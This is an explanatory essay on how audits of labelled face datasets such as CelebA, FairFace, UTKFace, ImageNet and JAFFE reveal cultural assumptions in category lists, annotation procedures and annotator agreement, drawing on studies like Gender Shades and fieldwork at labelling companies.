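# Audits of Labelled Face Datasets: What Annotation Schemes Reveal about Cultural Assumptions in Computer Vision

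## Face datasets, their labels and what it means to audit them

A labelled face dataset is a collection of face photographs, each with recorded values, or labels, such as "Smiling = yes" or "Race = Black". Researchers in computer vision, the branch of computer science that deals with images, use these datasets to train and test software. In training, the software processes many faces together with their labels and adjusts itself until it can predict the label of a new face. In testing, it predicts labels from the photographs alone, and the researchers count how often its predictions match the recorded labels. A benchmark dataset is one that many research groups share so that they can compare results. An attribute is the property that a label records, such as smiling or age.

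The labels in a face dataset record people's decisions, and some of those decisions rest on judgements that hold only in a particular place, period or social group, such as what counts as a big nose, whether Latino is a race, or at what age a woman stops being young. A cultural assumption is a judgement of this kind recorded as if it were a fact that held everywhere. Researchers audit face datasets to find such assumptions.

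CelebA is a good dataset to follow through the whole process because it is large, fairly old and still in use. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*, built it to train a system that predicts facial attributes, and presented it at a conference in 2015. The download page, *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset*, maintained by MMLAB at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, lists 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities, with 40 yes-or-no attributes for each photograph. That comes to a little over eight million labels. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, reviewed 558 articles on algorithmic fairness from 2014 to mid-2021 and found CelebA in 16 of them. Only nine datasets appeared in ten or more articles, and CelebA was the only image dataset among them.

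Two other datasets, FairFace and UTKFace, often appear alongside it. FairFace (Kärkkäinen and Joo, 2019) contains 108,501 faces, mostly from the photo-sharing site Flickr, balanced across seven race groups because White faces dominated existing collections. UTKFace contains over 20,000 faces of people aged 0 to 116, each labelled with an age, one of two sexes and one of five race values. *FineFACE* (2024) still used all three as standard benchmarks for measuring the fairness of facial attribute software.

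### How a labelled face dataset comes about

An audit starts with the category list, the set of values that annotators (the people who assign the labels) may choose from. CelebA's 40 attributes differ in kind. "Eyeglasses" and "Wearing Hat" describe things that nearly anyone can see. "Big Nose" and "Narrow Eyes" compare a face with a normal nose or eye that Liu and colleagues never specify. "Attractive" is an evaluative label, since choosing it means judging the face. The list includes "Male" but not "Female", so women are recorded as not male. "Blurry" describes the image rather than the person.

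For the race categories in FairFace, Kärkkäinen and Joo started with those of the US Census Bureau, which usually treats Latino as an ethnicity. They made Latino a race because they reasoned that people can judge it from a face. They also split Asian into East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian, and added Middle Eastern, because these groups "look clearly distinct".

CelebA took its photographs from an earlier collection, CelebFaces, with about twenty pictures of each celebrity. Liu and colleagues mention in a footnote that professional photographers took them, so most of these faces had good light and probably some preparation. For UTKFace, Zhang, Song and Qi (2017), in *Age Progression/Regression by Conditional Adversarial Autoencoder*, drew on two existing collections. These had few newborn or very old faces, so they also searched the web for words such as "baby", "boy" and "15 years old".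 Kärkkäinen and Joo object to that method because a search for "Asian boy" may return only the most stereotypical faces. They sampled from Flickr instead, labelled a first batch of 7,125 faces, used it to estimate the racial make-up of each country's photographs, and stopped taking pictures from the US and Europe once they had enough White faces. They dropped the categories for Native Americans, Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders because they found very few of them.

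Annotators then need to know what each value means and how to handle doubtful cases. Liu and colleagues say only that "a professional labeling company" labelled CelebA, and they don't report the instructions, the number of annotators per image or any rule for settling disagreements. For FACET, a set of 32,000 images, Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues (2023) at Meta trained annotators from several regions, including Latin America, Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia, and let them answer "cannot be determined". CelebA annotators had to choose yes or no even when they couldn't tell whether someone had high cheekbones. Both datasets contain perceived labels, which annotators assign from a person's appearance, rather than self-reported labels, which come from the person in the picture.

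When several annotators label the same image, the dataset's makers need a rule for combining their answers. For FairFace, three workers from Amazon's online job marketplace, Mechanical Turk, judged each face. If at least two agreed, Kärkkäinen and Joo took their answer as "ground-truth". If all three differed, Kärkkäinen and Joo sent the image to three new workers, and discarded it if those three also all differed. This rule is not very strict, because workers who guessed at random among seven race groups would still produce at least two matching answers on about 39% of faces in the first round. When a question has only two possible answers, such as male or female, at least two of the three workers must agree, so the rule never rejects a face.

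Kärkkäinen and Joo knew that the labels were still noisy, so they trained a model on them, ran it over the dataset, and rechecked by hand every face where the model's label differed from the workers'. This procedure catches slips, but it is much less likely to catch a mistake that most workers made in the same way, because the model would learn that mistake and its label would match theirs.

According to AICIP, the research group that made UTKFace, an algorithm named DEX estimated the dataset's age, sex and race values, and a single human annotator double-checked them. ETH Zurich's *IMDB-WIKI* describes DEX as a method for estimating age.

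Finally the makers publish the dataset, nearly always with one value per image and attribute. This discards information about how far the annotators agreed. In FairFace, a face that all three workers called Latino has the same label as a face that two called Latino and one called White. Gustafson and colleagues kept more of this information for skin tone in FACET. Three annotators each picked at least two neighbouring shades on the ten-level Monk scale, and the dataset gives the number of times they chose each shade.

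An annotation scheme consists of the category list, the instructions, the annotators and the rule for combining their labels. The CelebA download includes the labels that such a scheme produced, but very little of the scheme itself.

### Auditing the labels and auditing the model

Liu and colleagues report that their system predicted "Attractive" correctly for 81% of CelebA's test faces. An error audit would treat the recorded labels as correct and check whether the system is equally accurate for men and women, or for younger and older faces. A label-level audit examines the labels themselves, including what "correctly" can mean when a label is the opinion of whichever workers the labelling company happened to use. This second kind of audit doesn't require a model. *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (2026) is a recent example.

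In the best-known error audit, *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested commercial software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classifies faces as male or female. Error rates were between 20.8% and 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Because existing benchmarks contained few dark-skinned women, the researchers built their own test set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Three annotators, including the two researchers, assigned the labels. They based the sex labels on each parliamentarian's name, title ("Mr" or "Ms") and photograph, and Buolamwini and Gebru state that these labels mean "perceived as" a woman or a man. The annotators labelled skin on the Fitzpatrick scale, whose six types dermatologists use to judge the risk of skin cancer,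 and a dermatologist made the final decision. Buolamwini and Gebru then merged types I to III into "lighter" and IV to VI into "darker", because someone judging skin from a photograph, without a measuring instrument, can easily be off by one type.

According to *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), a follow-up study in 2019 found that the firms in Gender Shades had updated their systems and cut the gaps substantially, but the improvement was narrow. In *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) tested Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai on photographs of 80 celebrities in October 2019. On gender, the accuracy gap between the groups with the highest and lowest accuracy was 0.25 percentage points for Microsoft and 0.5 for Amazon, both covered by earlier public audits, and 19.1 for Clarifai, which those audits had not covered. On age, which the earlier audits had not tested, Microsoft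 and Amazon both had gaps of about 29 points.

Their test set also shows how much an error audit depends on its own labels. Raji and colleagues sorted the celebrities into "darker" and "lighter" using Fitzpatrick types and ethnicities taken from fan websites. They calculated each person's age in a picture from the date of birth and the upload date, so a photograph uploaded ten years after it was taken would count against a system that guessed the age correctly.

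By 2025 and 2026 error audits had become routine and official bodies were running some of them, but gaps in accuracy between demographic groups remained. NIST, the US standards institute, found in December 2019 that most face-matching algorithms had such gaps, and Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reported in September 2026 that this was still true in NIST's latest results. In Britain, the National Physical Laboratory tested the algorithm police use to search their national database. At one of the less strict settings, the false positive rate (how often a search wrongly returns a match) was 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for black people, according to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*. The deputy commissioner of the ICO, the UK data protection regulator,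 complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learnt of the problem only a week earlier.

Bahiru, Sinshaw and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms*, still found that models misclassify female faces more often than male ones. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) tested classifiers on computer-generated faces. On images from one generator, the DeepFace classifier got the gender of Black women right only 32.5% of the time. A classifier from the FairFace project was at least 95.5% accurate for women of every racial group. Because generated faces don't belong to real people, their gender labels can't be checked against anyone's actual gender.

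Some critics reject the very task of classifying gender from faces. *Fairness through Feedback* (2025) argues that gender is a matter of self-identification, which software cannot determine from a face. It cites a 2019 test in which commercial services did consistently worse on transgender people and could not classify non-binary people at all. Better accuracy would not help non-binary people, because the category list has no label for them.

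### Where a cultural assumption can enter

Cultural assumptions get into labels at three points: which categories exist, whom the annotators put in which category, and which labels go together.

A woman from Bogotá could be labelled "Latino" in FairFace, but in UTKFace she falls under "Others", a group that AICIP explains as "like Hispanic, Latino, Middle Eastern". CelebA has no attribute for race, though it has one for "Pale Skin" and none for dark skin. Even careful annotators can't fix these problems, because they can only choose from the labels they are given.

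Even people who accept the same list may apply it differently. An annotator has to decide where "Young" ends and when lips are "Big", and someone who grew up among other faces may well draw the line elsewhere. An annotator's own skin tone can even affect how they see someone else's, so Gustafson and colleagues had three people rate the skin tone of each person pictured. They also single out "attractive", "big lips" and "chubby" in CelebA as subjective and potentially harmful.

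Assumptions are harder to spot when they lie in how labels go together, since each label may look harmless alone. When Liu and colleagues grouped the 40 attributes by the weights their system had learned for them, "Attractive" and "Heavy Makeup" fell into the same group. They presented this as a sign that the system had learned meaningful relations between attributes. An auditor would suspect an assumption about what makes a face, and in practice a woman's face, attractive. The pattern alone doesn't prove this. A celebrity who sits for a professional photographer is likely to be both made up and good-looking, so the two labels could coincide even if the annotators had no opinion about makeup. Telling these explanations apart requires evidence beyond the published labels.

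### Reliability, validity and kappa

A label is reliable if repeated labelling gives the same answer, and valid if it measures the property it is named after. A perfectly reliable label can still be invalid. An algorithm such as DEX will normally return the same age when run twice on the same picture, whether or not that age is right.

Even if all three annotators and the dermatologist in Gender Shades had agreed on the skin type of every face, they would still have been judging portraits, and Buolamwini and Gebru mention that every Swedish parliamentarian had a shadow on the face. Agreement among people who look at the same shadow is weak evidence about the skin under it. The scale itself is also open to doubt. According to Gustafson and colleagues, it came from work on how easily people get sunburnt and has too few distinctions among darker skin tones. Merging six types into two makes the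 labels more robust against small errors, but it does not help when the shadow moves someone from the lighter half of the scale to the darker one.

The usual measure of reliability is kappa, which corrects the agreement between annotators for the agreement that they would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A chance-corrected agreement score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. Cohen's kappa is the version for two annotators. It estimates chance agreement by multiplying the rates at which the two annotators give each possible answer, then adding up the products.

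Suppose two annotators label faces as "Chubby" or not, each answers "no" 90% of the time, and they agree on 85% of the images. If they answered at random at the same rates, they would both say "no" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the images and both say "yes" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they would agree on 82% by chance. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17.

In the counts behind this number, both annotators say "no" to 825 of 1,000 images, both say "yes" to 25, and they disagree on the other 150. Each says "yes" 100 times, so when one calls a face chubby, the other agrees only one time in four.

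If the two answers had been equally common, chance agreement would have been only 50%, and the same 85% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.70. Statisticians have long argued over whether this sensitivity to rare answers is a defect. For auditors, it mostly means that they should not directly compare the kappa of a rare attribute with that of a common one.

Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to three or more annotators and uses the same formula. Observed agreement is the share of annotator pairs who gave the same answer, averaged over all images. If two workers call a face Latino and one calls it White, one of the three pairs agrees, so that face contributes a third to the average. Chance agreement is the sum of the squares of each answer's share of all the answers given. The annotators can differ from image to image, which suits datasets that rely on online workers.

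Nobody can compute either version from CelebA as published, because the file holds only one value for each attribute of each image. To measure the labels' reliability, an auditor has to have the faces labelled again.

Even a high kappa would not rule out cultural assumptions, because annotators who share an assumption agree with one another, which raises kappa. If everyone at a labelling company found the same celebrities attractive, the label would be highly reliable, but it would measure the taste of the company's staff. Detecting a shared assumption requires annotators from a different background or a comparison with evidence from outside the photographs, such as an instrument's reading of the skin or the person's own answer.

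## What category lists and dataset papers reveal

An auditor can learn a lot about a face dataset without checking its labels. The category list shows which answers the annotators could give, and the makers' paper, website or readme file may explain where the list came from. These documents are usually free to read and often stay available longer than the images, so one team can compare dozens of datasets this way.

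### Race and gender in 92 datasets

Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues (2020), in *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity*, studied how the makers of image datasets define race and gender. To find datasets that researchers use in practice, they began with research papers. In December 2019 they searched the digital libraries of the ACM and the IEEE, two of the largest professional associations in computing, for terms such as "facial recognition". They downloaded 18,661 manuscripts from the ACM and 4,000 from the IEEE, which left 16,505 after they removed duplicates. They kept the 781 that had face recognition or face classification as an author keyword, and then the 277 of those that dated from 2014 to 2019.

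They went through these 277 papers by hand and listed every dataset mentioned, even in a literature review, which gave 160. The team kept only the image datasets, which excluded many that held video, sound or 3D models. They also left out datasets that didn't show people and two that had no documentation, and counted several versions of a dataset as one unless the versions differed a lot. That left 92. This method favours datasets that academics write about, so a company's private collection would rarely be included. Each dataset also counts once, however many faces it holds.

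Three of the four researchers then read the papers, websites and slides for each dataset. They noted whether the dataset included race or gender information, and whether this described individual images or only the dataset as a whole (for example, "56% female"). They also noted whether the makers explained where their categories came from and how they had labelled the images. The coders discussed their decisions as they went and the first author checked every entry, but the team doesn't report how often the coders agreed before discussion.

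Of the 92 datasets, 34 had no information on race or gender. Another 25 gave only totals, and among these only the makers of VGGFace2 named a source, Freebase, an online collection of facts about people and things. The remaining 33 had labels on individual images. All 33 labelled gender, and 15 also labelled race.

| What the makers explained | Race labels (15 datasets) | Gender labels (33 datasets) |
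|---|---|---|
| Both the source of the categories and the labelling procedure | 3 | 2 |
| Only the labelling procedure | 3 | 2 |
| Neither | 9 | 29 |

The race column overstates how many datasets have explained race categories, because Scheuerman and colleagues counted skin colour as race. Two of the three datasets with a full explanation, the parliamentary portraits from Gender Shades and IBM's Diversity in Faces, have no race categories. Only one dataset out of 15, the 10k US Adult Faces Database, has race categories whose source its makers explained.

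The gender column probably slightly undercounts the datasets that explain their labels. For 10k US Adult Faces, twelve online workers judged the gender and race of each face, and the Indian Movie Face Database took actors' gender from the film site IMDb. The study itself reports both facts, but neither dataset is among the four it credits with an explanation. Adding them would raise the count only to 6 of 33, but the difference shows that the counts depend on what a coder accepts as an explanation.

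A missing explanation can mean that a dataset's makers had no procedure, or that they had one but didn't document it. Scheuerman and colleagues admit that they often had to infer what the documentation left unstated, and they recommend interviewing the makers. Fabris and colleagues partly did this for their survey of fairness datasets by writing to the people responsible for them, 79 of whom sent corrections or comments. They also found that existing documentation often doesn't reach the people who need it. The makers of the BUPT Faces collection presented it as only the second face dataset with race labels, when at least four others were already available.

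Scheuerman and colleagues found that the same makers described lighting, image quality and camera angles at length, so lack of space is not a good excuse for the gaps. The makers of the FERET face collection, which dates from 1993, at least gave a reason. They acknowledged questions about the ages, races and sexes in it, but said that the key issue at that stage was how algorithms performed on a large number of people.

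### Missing and lopsided categories

The Radboud Faces Database has two racial groups, "Caucasian" and "Moroccan". The division makes some sense in the Netherlands, where the database comes from and where people of Moroccan descent are one of the largest minorities, but it is absurd as a list of human races. If someone used the labels elsewhere, software trained on them would have to put a Korean face in one group or the other.

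For MS-Celeb-1M, a celebrity dataset that Microsoft has since withdrawn, the makers used the categories "Caucasian", "Mongoloid" and "Negroid" and called these "all the major races in the world". They also wrote that the diversity of their celebrities was "guaranteed by the large scale" of the dataset. Scale does not guarantee diversity, since a million more pictures of American actors would add very little of it.

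Gender lists vary much less. Nearly all the datasets offer "male" and "female" or "man" and "woman". The one exception Scheuerman and colleagues found is RAF-DB, a set of emotional faces in which 5% of the people are labelled "unsure". That label records the annotators' doubt rather than a third gender.

PubFig, a collection of public figures, is the oddest case. It has labels for "male" and "attractive woman", but none for "female" or "attractive man". The gender of a woman whom the annotators didn't find attractive is therefore recorded only as not male, while men aren't rated for attractiveness at all. The double standard is visible in the list itself, without observing the annotators at work.

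The list shows much less about how the annotators used it. PubFig's makers gave each question to three online workers and kept a label only if all three agreed, which produced over 125,000 labels. For "attractive woman", this rule discards the faces on which tastes differ. An auditor who has only the documents can't tell how many faces were discarded, whether the women labelled attractive were mostly young or light-skinned, or how software later used the labels.

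A dataset's documentation can still show that a labelling rule is flawed. MORPH is a collection of photographs from public records, with several pictures of many of the people in it. The records gave 33 of these people more than one race. Scheuerman and colleagues attribute the method for resolving these conflicts to MORPH's makers, but they cite a 2017 report by Garrett Bingham and Ben Yip on cleaning the data. A person could get the race that appeared on at least half of their pictures, or the one on which the team reached wide consensus after looking at the pictures one by one. If the race was still hard to guess, for instance because the person was of mixed race, the label became "Other". The half rule fails when someone has two pictures labelled with different races, because both races qualify. More importantly, the people whose records had shown that the labels were unstable ended up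 with a single label like everyone else.

Scheuerman and colleagues describe their own viewpoint as Western. All four work in the United States, one is Black and three are white, and they say that the theories of race and gender they used are largely Western. This probably affected what they noticed. American researchers are well placed to spot a missing non-binary option or a borrowed census category, but may be slower to notice the absence of a distinction of caste, tribe or region that matters to the people in the pictures. Scheuerman and colleagues also treated "race", "ethnicity" and "skin colour" as one concept, because the documents used the first two interchangeably, and this could hide a difference that some dataset makers intended.

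They did notice one rule from outside the West. In the terms of use, the makers of the Iranian Face Database promise that its images of women will never appear in any publication. This rule is also a cultural judgement about faces, but category lists don't include it.

### Where the lists come from

Some dataset makers in the study took their race categories from the US census, as Kärkkäinen and Joo did for FairFace. None of them discussed the history of those categories. Scheuerman and colleagues write that the census first distinguished only free people from slaves and later had European, African and Native American groups, though the first census, in 1790, actually counted free white people, other free people and slaves. The categories have kept changing with politics because they determine how people are counted.

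The same person can be assigned a different race depending on which form a dataset's makers had in mind. 10k US Adult Faces lists "Hispanic" next to "White" and "Black", but notes that the 1990 census asked about Hispanic origin separately, so the groups probably overlap. Its list came from the demographic groups that were common among the Mechanical Turk workers in its experiments, so it reflects that American-run labour market about as much as it does the faces.

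"Mongoloid" and "Negroid" are left over from the racial science of earlier centuries. Other lists come from earlier datasets. Buolamwini and Gebru used "male" and "female" in Gender Shades because the benchmarks and commercial systems they tested used them. This was reasonable, since it's hard to check a system's answers against categories it doesn't have. But if every new dataset follows the previous ones for the same reason, the list can stay in use without anyone having to defend it.

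Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, and the artist Trevor Paglen write in *Excavating AI*, an essay published online in September 2019, that the race labels in UTKFace recall the groups of the South African apartheid regime. The labels are "White", "Black", "Asian", "Indian" and "Others", and the regime's groups were Black, White, Coloured and Indian. Crawford and Paglen offer no evidence that the makers of UTKFace had South Africa in mind. PubFig, an older dataset, has "White", "Asian", "Black" and "Indian", so a convention within computer vision seems a more likely source.

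The comparison is more useful as a warning about method. The apartheid state classified people partly by "appearance" and reclassified many of them, some more than once. Crawford and Paglen contrast this with the American "one-drop" rule, under which a single African ancestor made a person Black. Two governments could thus assign different races to the same person. Only a comparison of labels can show whether two datasets with the same category names agree any better.

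### Finer measurements at IBM

One response to crude categories is to measure faces in more detail, which IBM tried in 2019 after critics had shown that its software worked badly on darker faces. In *Diversity in Faces*, Merler, Ratha and colleagues (2019) used ten sets of measurements to describe each of about 970,000 faces from Flickr photographs. They argued that age, gender and skin colour could not capture how much faces differ.

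Three of the ten sets consist of 28 distances and proportions, such as the height of the nose or the width of the mouth relative to the face. Others cover symmetry, the contrast between the lips, eyes or eyebrows and the skin around them, and the position of the head. For skin colour they replaced categories with an angle, calculated for each pixel of skin:

ITA = arctan((L − 50) / b) × 180 / π

Here L is the pixel's brightness and b its yellowness, and a higher angle means lighter skin. The formula needs no annotator or list of skin types, but the lighting and camera still affect the result because the team had only photographs.

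Merler and colleagues used both software and people to label age and gender. The software was DEX, which also produced the first draft of UTKFace's labels and which they say is "not likely to be fair". Three online workers also chose "male" or "female" for each face. The software's gender scores, which run from 0 to 1, average 0.27, while the workers' labels average 0.49. This gap is hard to explain unless one of the methods is often wrong.

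Merler and colleagues also calculated how varied each measurement was, expressed as a number of equally common groups. For the software's gender score they got 4.4, and suggested that this might reflect "sub-classes" beyond the usual two. But they had evidently split the scale from 0 to 1 into six bands. One of their formulas defines evenness as diversity divided by the number of groups, and dividing the diversity value in that formula (3.441) by the evenness value (0.573) gives six. The 4.4 therefore describes how the scores were spread over these bands, which reflects how confident the software was rather than how many genders there are.

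The facial measurements remind Crawford and Paglen of craniometry, the nineteenth-century practice of measuring skulls to rank races by intelligence. This is an unfair description of what IBM did, since its team wanted to check that a dataset contained many kinds of faces and made no claims about anyone's mind. But Crawford and Paglen are right to ask why the observation that skin colour predicts race poorly should lead to measuring skull shape. Merler and colleagues use that observation to justify the measurements, although their dataset has no race labels to predict.

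Merler and colleagues used two gender categories, though they acknowledged that an incomplete set could lead to technology that doesn't work fairly for everyone.

### ImageNet's categories for people

*Excavating AI* mainly criticizes ImageNet, a collection of over 14 million images that did more than any other dataset to advance object recognition. ImageNet has a large section on people, though it isn't a face dataset. Its makers took their categories from WordNet, a database of English words begun at Princeton in the 1980s. They entered each noun into image search engines, and Mechanical Turk workers then clicked on the results that matched the definition.

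The central charge of Crawford and Paglen's essay is that ImageNet's makers assumed every noun has a visible essence that a camera can record. That assumption works for Burmese cats, but ImageNet also had 2,832 categories for people, including "debtor", "snob", "kleptomaniac", "bad person" and several slurs. Crawford and Paglen found a woman asleep in an aeroplane seat under "snob" and a child in sunglasses under "failure, loser". "Assistant professor" and "associate professor" were separate categories, although a promotion doesn't change a person's face. The charge clearly holds for "debtor", because debt isn't visible.

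Some of their other evidence is weaker. They see the outlines of a worldview in the fullest categories, which were "gal" (1,664 images), "grandfather" (1,662), "dad" (1,643) and "chief executive officer" (1,614). These counts differ by about 3%, and they depend on what the search engines returned and how many results the workers confirmed.

To show the effects of ImageNet's person categories, Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen had a program called ImageNet Roulette trained only on the dataset's images of people. Visitors uploaded photos of themselves and received labels, which were often insulting. The project showed what software learns from such labels, but not that any company had built such software. Most researchers trained on a subset of 1,000 categories made for an annual competition, and only three of those categories are kinds of people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player.

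ImageNet's makers largely accepted the criticism of the categories. According to the essay, they had already taken the person images offline in January 2019. In *Towards Fairer Datasets*, Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) described what they planned to do and explained that in 2009 the makers had removed only words that WordNet marked as "offensive", "derogatory" or similar. WordNet had left many such words unmarked.

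Twelve graduate students from four countries reviewed all 2,832 categories and flagged 1,593 as unsafe, either because they were offensive in themselves or because they could offend when misapplied, as with religion or sexual orientation. The team then asked which of the remaining 1,239 a picture can show. A picture can't show that someone is a philanthropist, for example. Only 158 categories passed, less than 6% of the original list.

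The remaining 1,081 rejected categories were inoffensive words that annotators had matched to photographs anyway, and Yang and colleagues concede that the results simply reflect the annotators' bias. They also warn that "safe" means only that a word is inoffensive, not that it is possible or ethical to infer it from a picture. The word lists now depend on what twelve students in one university department found offensive, which is itself a cultural judgement. The team recognised this and planned to let the public report further categories.

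Yang and colleagues had online workers label the gender, skin colour and age of the people pictured in the remaining categories. They decided not to publish the labels for individual images, and instead planned a web page where users could request a more balanced selection.

According to The Art Newspaper (2019), Crawford and Paglen welcomed the removal as a "first step" but doubted that such technical repairs would settle the deeper issues. They described it as covering half of 1.5 million images, whereas Yang and colleagues counted 600,040 images in the unsafe categories, out of about 1.18 million.

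The makers released the revised version in 2021. *The Nine Lives of ImageNet* (Luccioni and Crawford, 2024) gives its size as 19,167 categories, down from 21,841. The difference of 2,674 is exactly the number of person categories that failed one of the two tests, so the revision went through as planned, but hardly anyone used it. Luccioni and Crawford looked at 65 models trained on ImageNet in the largest public library of ready-made vision models. Twenty dated from after the release, but only one used the new version, while 24 used the 2011 version, which the official website no longer offers. They also still found troubling images and categories in the new version. Crawford was judging a response to her own essay, but anyone can repeat the count of models.

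### The dispute over JAFFE

Crawford and Paglen introduce their method with a much smaller dataset, the Japanese Female Facial Expression set, or JAFFE. It has 213 photographs of ten Japanese women posing expressions of happiness, sadness, surprise, anger, disgust and fear, as well as a neutral face. According to Crawford and Paglen, the dataset's makers implicitly assert that emotions are visible, that there are six of them plus a neutral state, and that a person's face has a fixed relationship to their true feelings.

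Michael Lyons, who made JAFFE with the psychologists Miyuki Kamachi and Jiro Gyoba, responded twice, in Lyons (2020), *Excavating "Excavating AI"*, and at greater length in Lyons (2021), *"Excavating AI" Re-excavated*. Lyons has a stake in the matter, but the documents support most of his factual corrections.

Lyons is right about the purpose of the dataset. *Excavating AI* describes JAFFE as a dataset meant to help machine-learning systems recognise emotions. Lyons explains that the team photographed it in 1996 to test a mathematical model of how the visual cortex represents faces by comparing the model with human judgements. The original study did not train software to classify anything. *Correction to: Excavating AI* (Crawford and Paglen, 2021) reports that the journal AI & Society, which had reprinted the essay, later deleted the sentence about JAFFE's purpose, but the web version still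 has it.

JAFFE did become a training set, though. The computer vision researcher Zhengyou Zhang heard a talk by Lyons and suggested training a neural network on the pictures, and many other researchers did the same. By 2007 there were so many such studies that Lyons publicly questioned their value.

Lyons is also right that the makers never claimed to have photographed feelings. They said that they had asked volunteers to pose. In the readme file, which Lyons quotes, they warned users that every face shows a mixture of emotions and that the label names only the strongest one, the expression they had asked for. The file also contains much more than the seven classes, or "organizing buckets", into which the essay says the pictures fall. Sixty Japanese women rated every picture on a five-point scale for each of the six expressions, so a smiling face has a score for disgust as well as happiness.

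The criticism applies better to people who used JAFFE later. Each file name contains a code for the pose, and many users treated that code as the correct label. When Zhang's network matched the codes more often than the sixty women's ratings did, Zhang wanted to announce that it had beaten humans. Lyons vetoed the claim because the raters did not know which pose each volunteer had intended, while the network had been trained on that information. Lyons accepts that users who skip the documentation might mistake the pose labels for emotions.

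Lyons objects that neither the JAFFE team nor Paul Ekman, the psychologist whose work made these six expressions standard, ever claimed that only six exist. Using five expressions in an experiment doesn't mean a researcher believes there are only five. That is a good answer to a charge about beliefs, but the rating sheet still had only six words on it, so a woman in Kyushu who saw embarrassment in a picture could not have recorded it.

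The essay also questions whether a neutral face exists. Lyons replies that the idea is not meaningless, but reports that the raters saw some expression in every supposedly expressionless picture, which rather supports Crawford and Paglen.

Lyons had a separate complaint about consent. The volunteers had agreed to non-commercial scientific use of their photographs, but the two authors showed them in exhibitions sponsored by Prada. A photograph in which one of the women was recognisable ended up for sale at Getty Images. The journal removed a figure from the essay over "copyright and consent concerns". Lyons also objects to grouping datasets like JAFFE, whose makers photographed volunteers under written terms, with collections that researchers copied from the web. The distinction matters to auditors, who can use a small laboratory set's documents to settle questions about consent and purpose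 that nobody can answer for a million Flickr pictures.

The best evidence of a cultural assumption in JAFFE is in its ratings, not in its category list or the essay. Gyoba had warned at the outset that Japanese raters would not reliably recognise fear, as earlier studies had found. The highest-rated word matched the pose in at least 80% of the pictures for five of the six expressions, but in 25% for fear. More of the fear pictures scored highest on surprise (31%) or disgust (28%).

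A later study by Lyons and colleagues compared Japanese and American viewers. Lyons shows two of its pictures. In one, an anger pose, 82% of the Japanese participants and 34% of the Americans saw anger. In the other, 66% of the Japanese and 18% of the Americans recognised disgust. Lyons chose these two as illustrations, so the typical gap may well be smaller.

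## Who applies the labels and under what instructions

JAFFE's documentation describes who rated its pictures, but most face datasets come with little information about their annotators. To find out how people assign labels, researchers have interviewed annotators, managers and clients, and sometimes watched them work.

### Sorting faces in Sofia

Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020), in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, studied two companies that label images for clients, visiting both in the summer of 2019. The one in Buenos Aires employed about 200 data workers, mostly young people from very poor neighbourhoods, at the minimum wage of $1.70 an hour. The one in Sofia had three salaried employees and about 60 freelancers, who were refugees and migrants from the Middle East and were paid per picture. Both practised "impact sourcing", which means hiring poor or vulnerable people to provide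 services at low prices.

The researchers observed projects, read clients' instructions and held 24 interviews. They spoke to six people in Buenos Aires and eleven in Sofia, including both founders. They also interviewed four managers at larger labelling companies in Iraq, Kenya and India, and four employees of a computer vision company in Berlin.

One of the Sofia projects consisted of labelling faces. A local computer vision company wanted to train a face recognition model for mobile phones, and the pictures looked like the ones people keep on their phones: selfies, family groups, a child holding a cat. The client's instructions came in a short email. Annotators had to draw a box around each face and give it three labels:

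- Sex: male or female
- Age: baby (0–2), boy or girl (2–16), man or woman (16–65), old man or old woman (65 and over)
- Ethnicity: Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino or Afroamerican

They also had to add five keywords of their own choice to each picture.

This list has no label for people from the Middle East, including the annotators' own families. Annotators would have to label a man from Lagos "Afroamerican". Three of the seven ethnicities are East Asian nationalities, which few people could reliably tell apart in a selfie, and there is no "unsure" option.

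The annotators all found sex, age and ethnicity straightforward, and were surprised when the researcher on site kept asking how they could tell. Ali, the annotator who managed the project, said that everything was clear, and zoomed in on the skin around one person's eyes to show how he recognised an old face. He remembered the lower age limit for "woman" as 15, though it was 16 in the email. None of the annotators had come to him with a question about this project. Eva, the company's founder, said that they would ask the client if in doubt, and that "we usually obey everything that they say".

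### How the client's categories prevail

Miceli and colleagues argue that biased labels come more from the client than from the annotators' own preconceptions, because annotators work with categories imposed from above and come to see them as natural. Earlier research had mostly blamed the annotators' preconceptions.

The study's best evidence comes from projects that did not involve faces. Elisabeth, a reviewer in Buenos Aires, described a job in which she was sure of her interpretation until the client rejected it, and then concluded that she had been wrong all along. In another project, a large company that was choosing between several labelling firms let the team invent its own categories for vehicles entering a petrol station. The team started with cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans, added pick-ups, SUVs and semi-trucks, and then wondered whether an SUV was a car. The analyst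 in charge of quality said that they tried to guess what the client would value most, so the client's expected preferences still shaped the categories even without instructions.

Doubtful cases went up the hierarchy, from the annotator to the reviewer, the team leader, the quality department and finally the client. The researchers saw this much more often than they saw annotators settle a question among themselves. In Sofia, when annotators marked damage to cars inconsistently, the company called them into the office until they all understood the pictures the same way. An auditor who later calculated kappa from such labels would partly be measuring how well those meetings had worked. In Buenos Aires, the quality analyst said that the client would not pay for cross-checking, so an auditor might have no data from which to calculate kappa.

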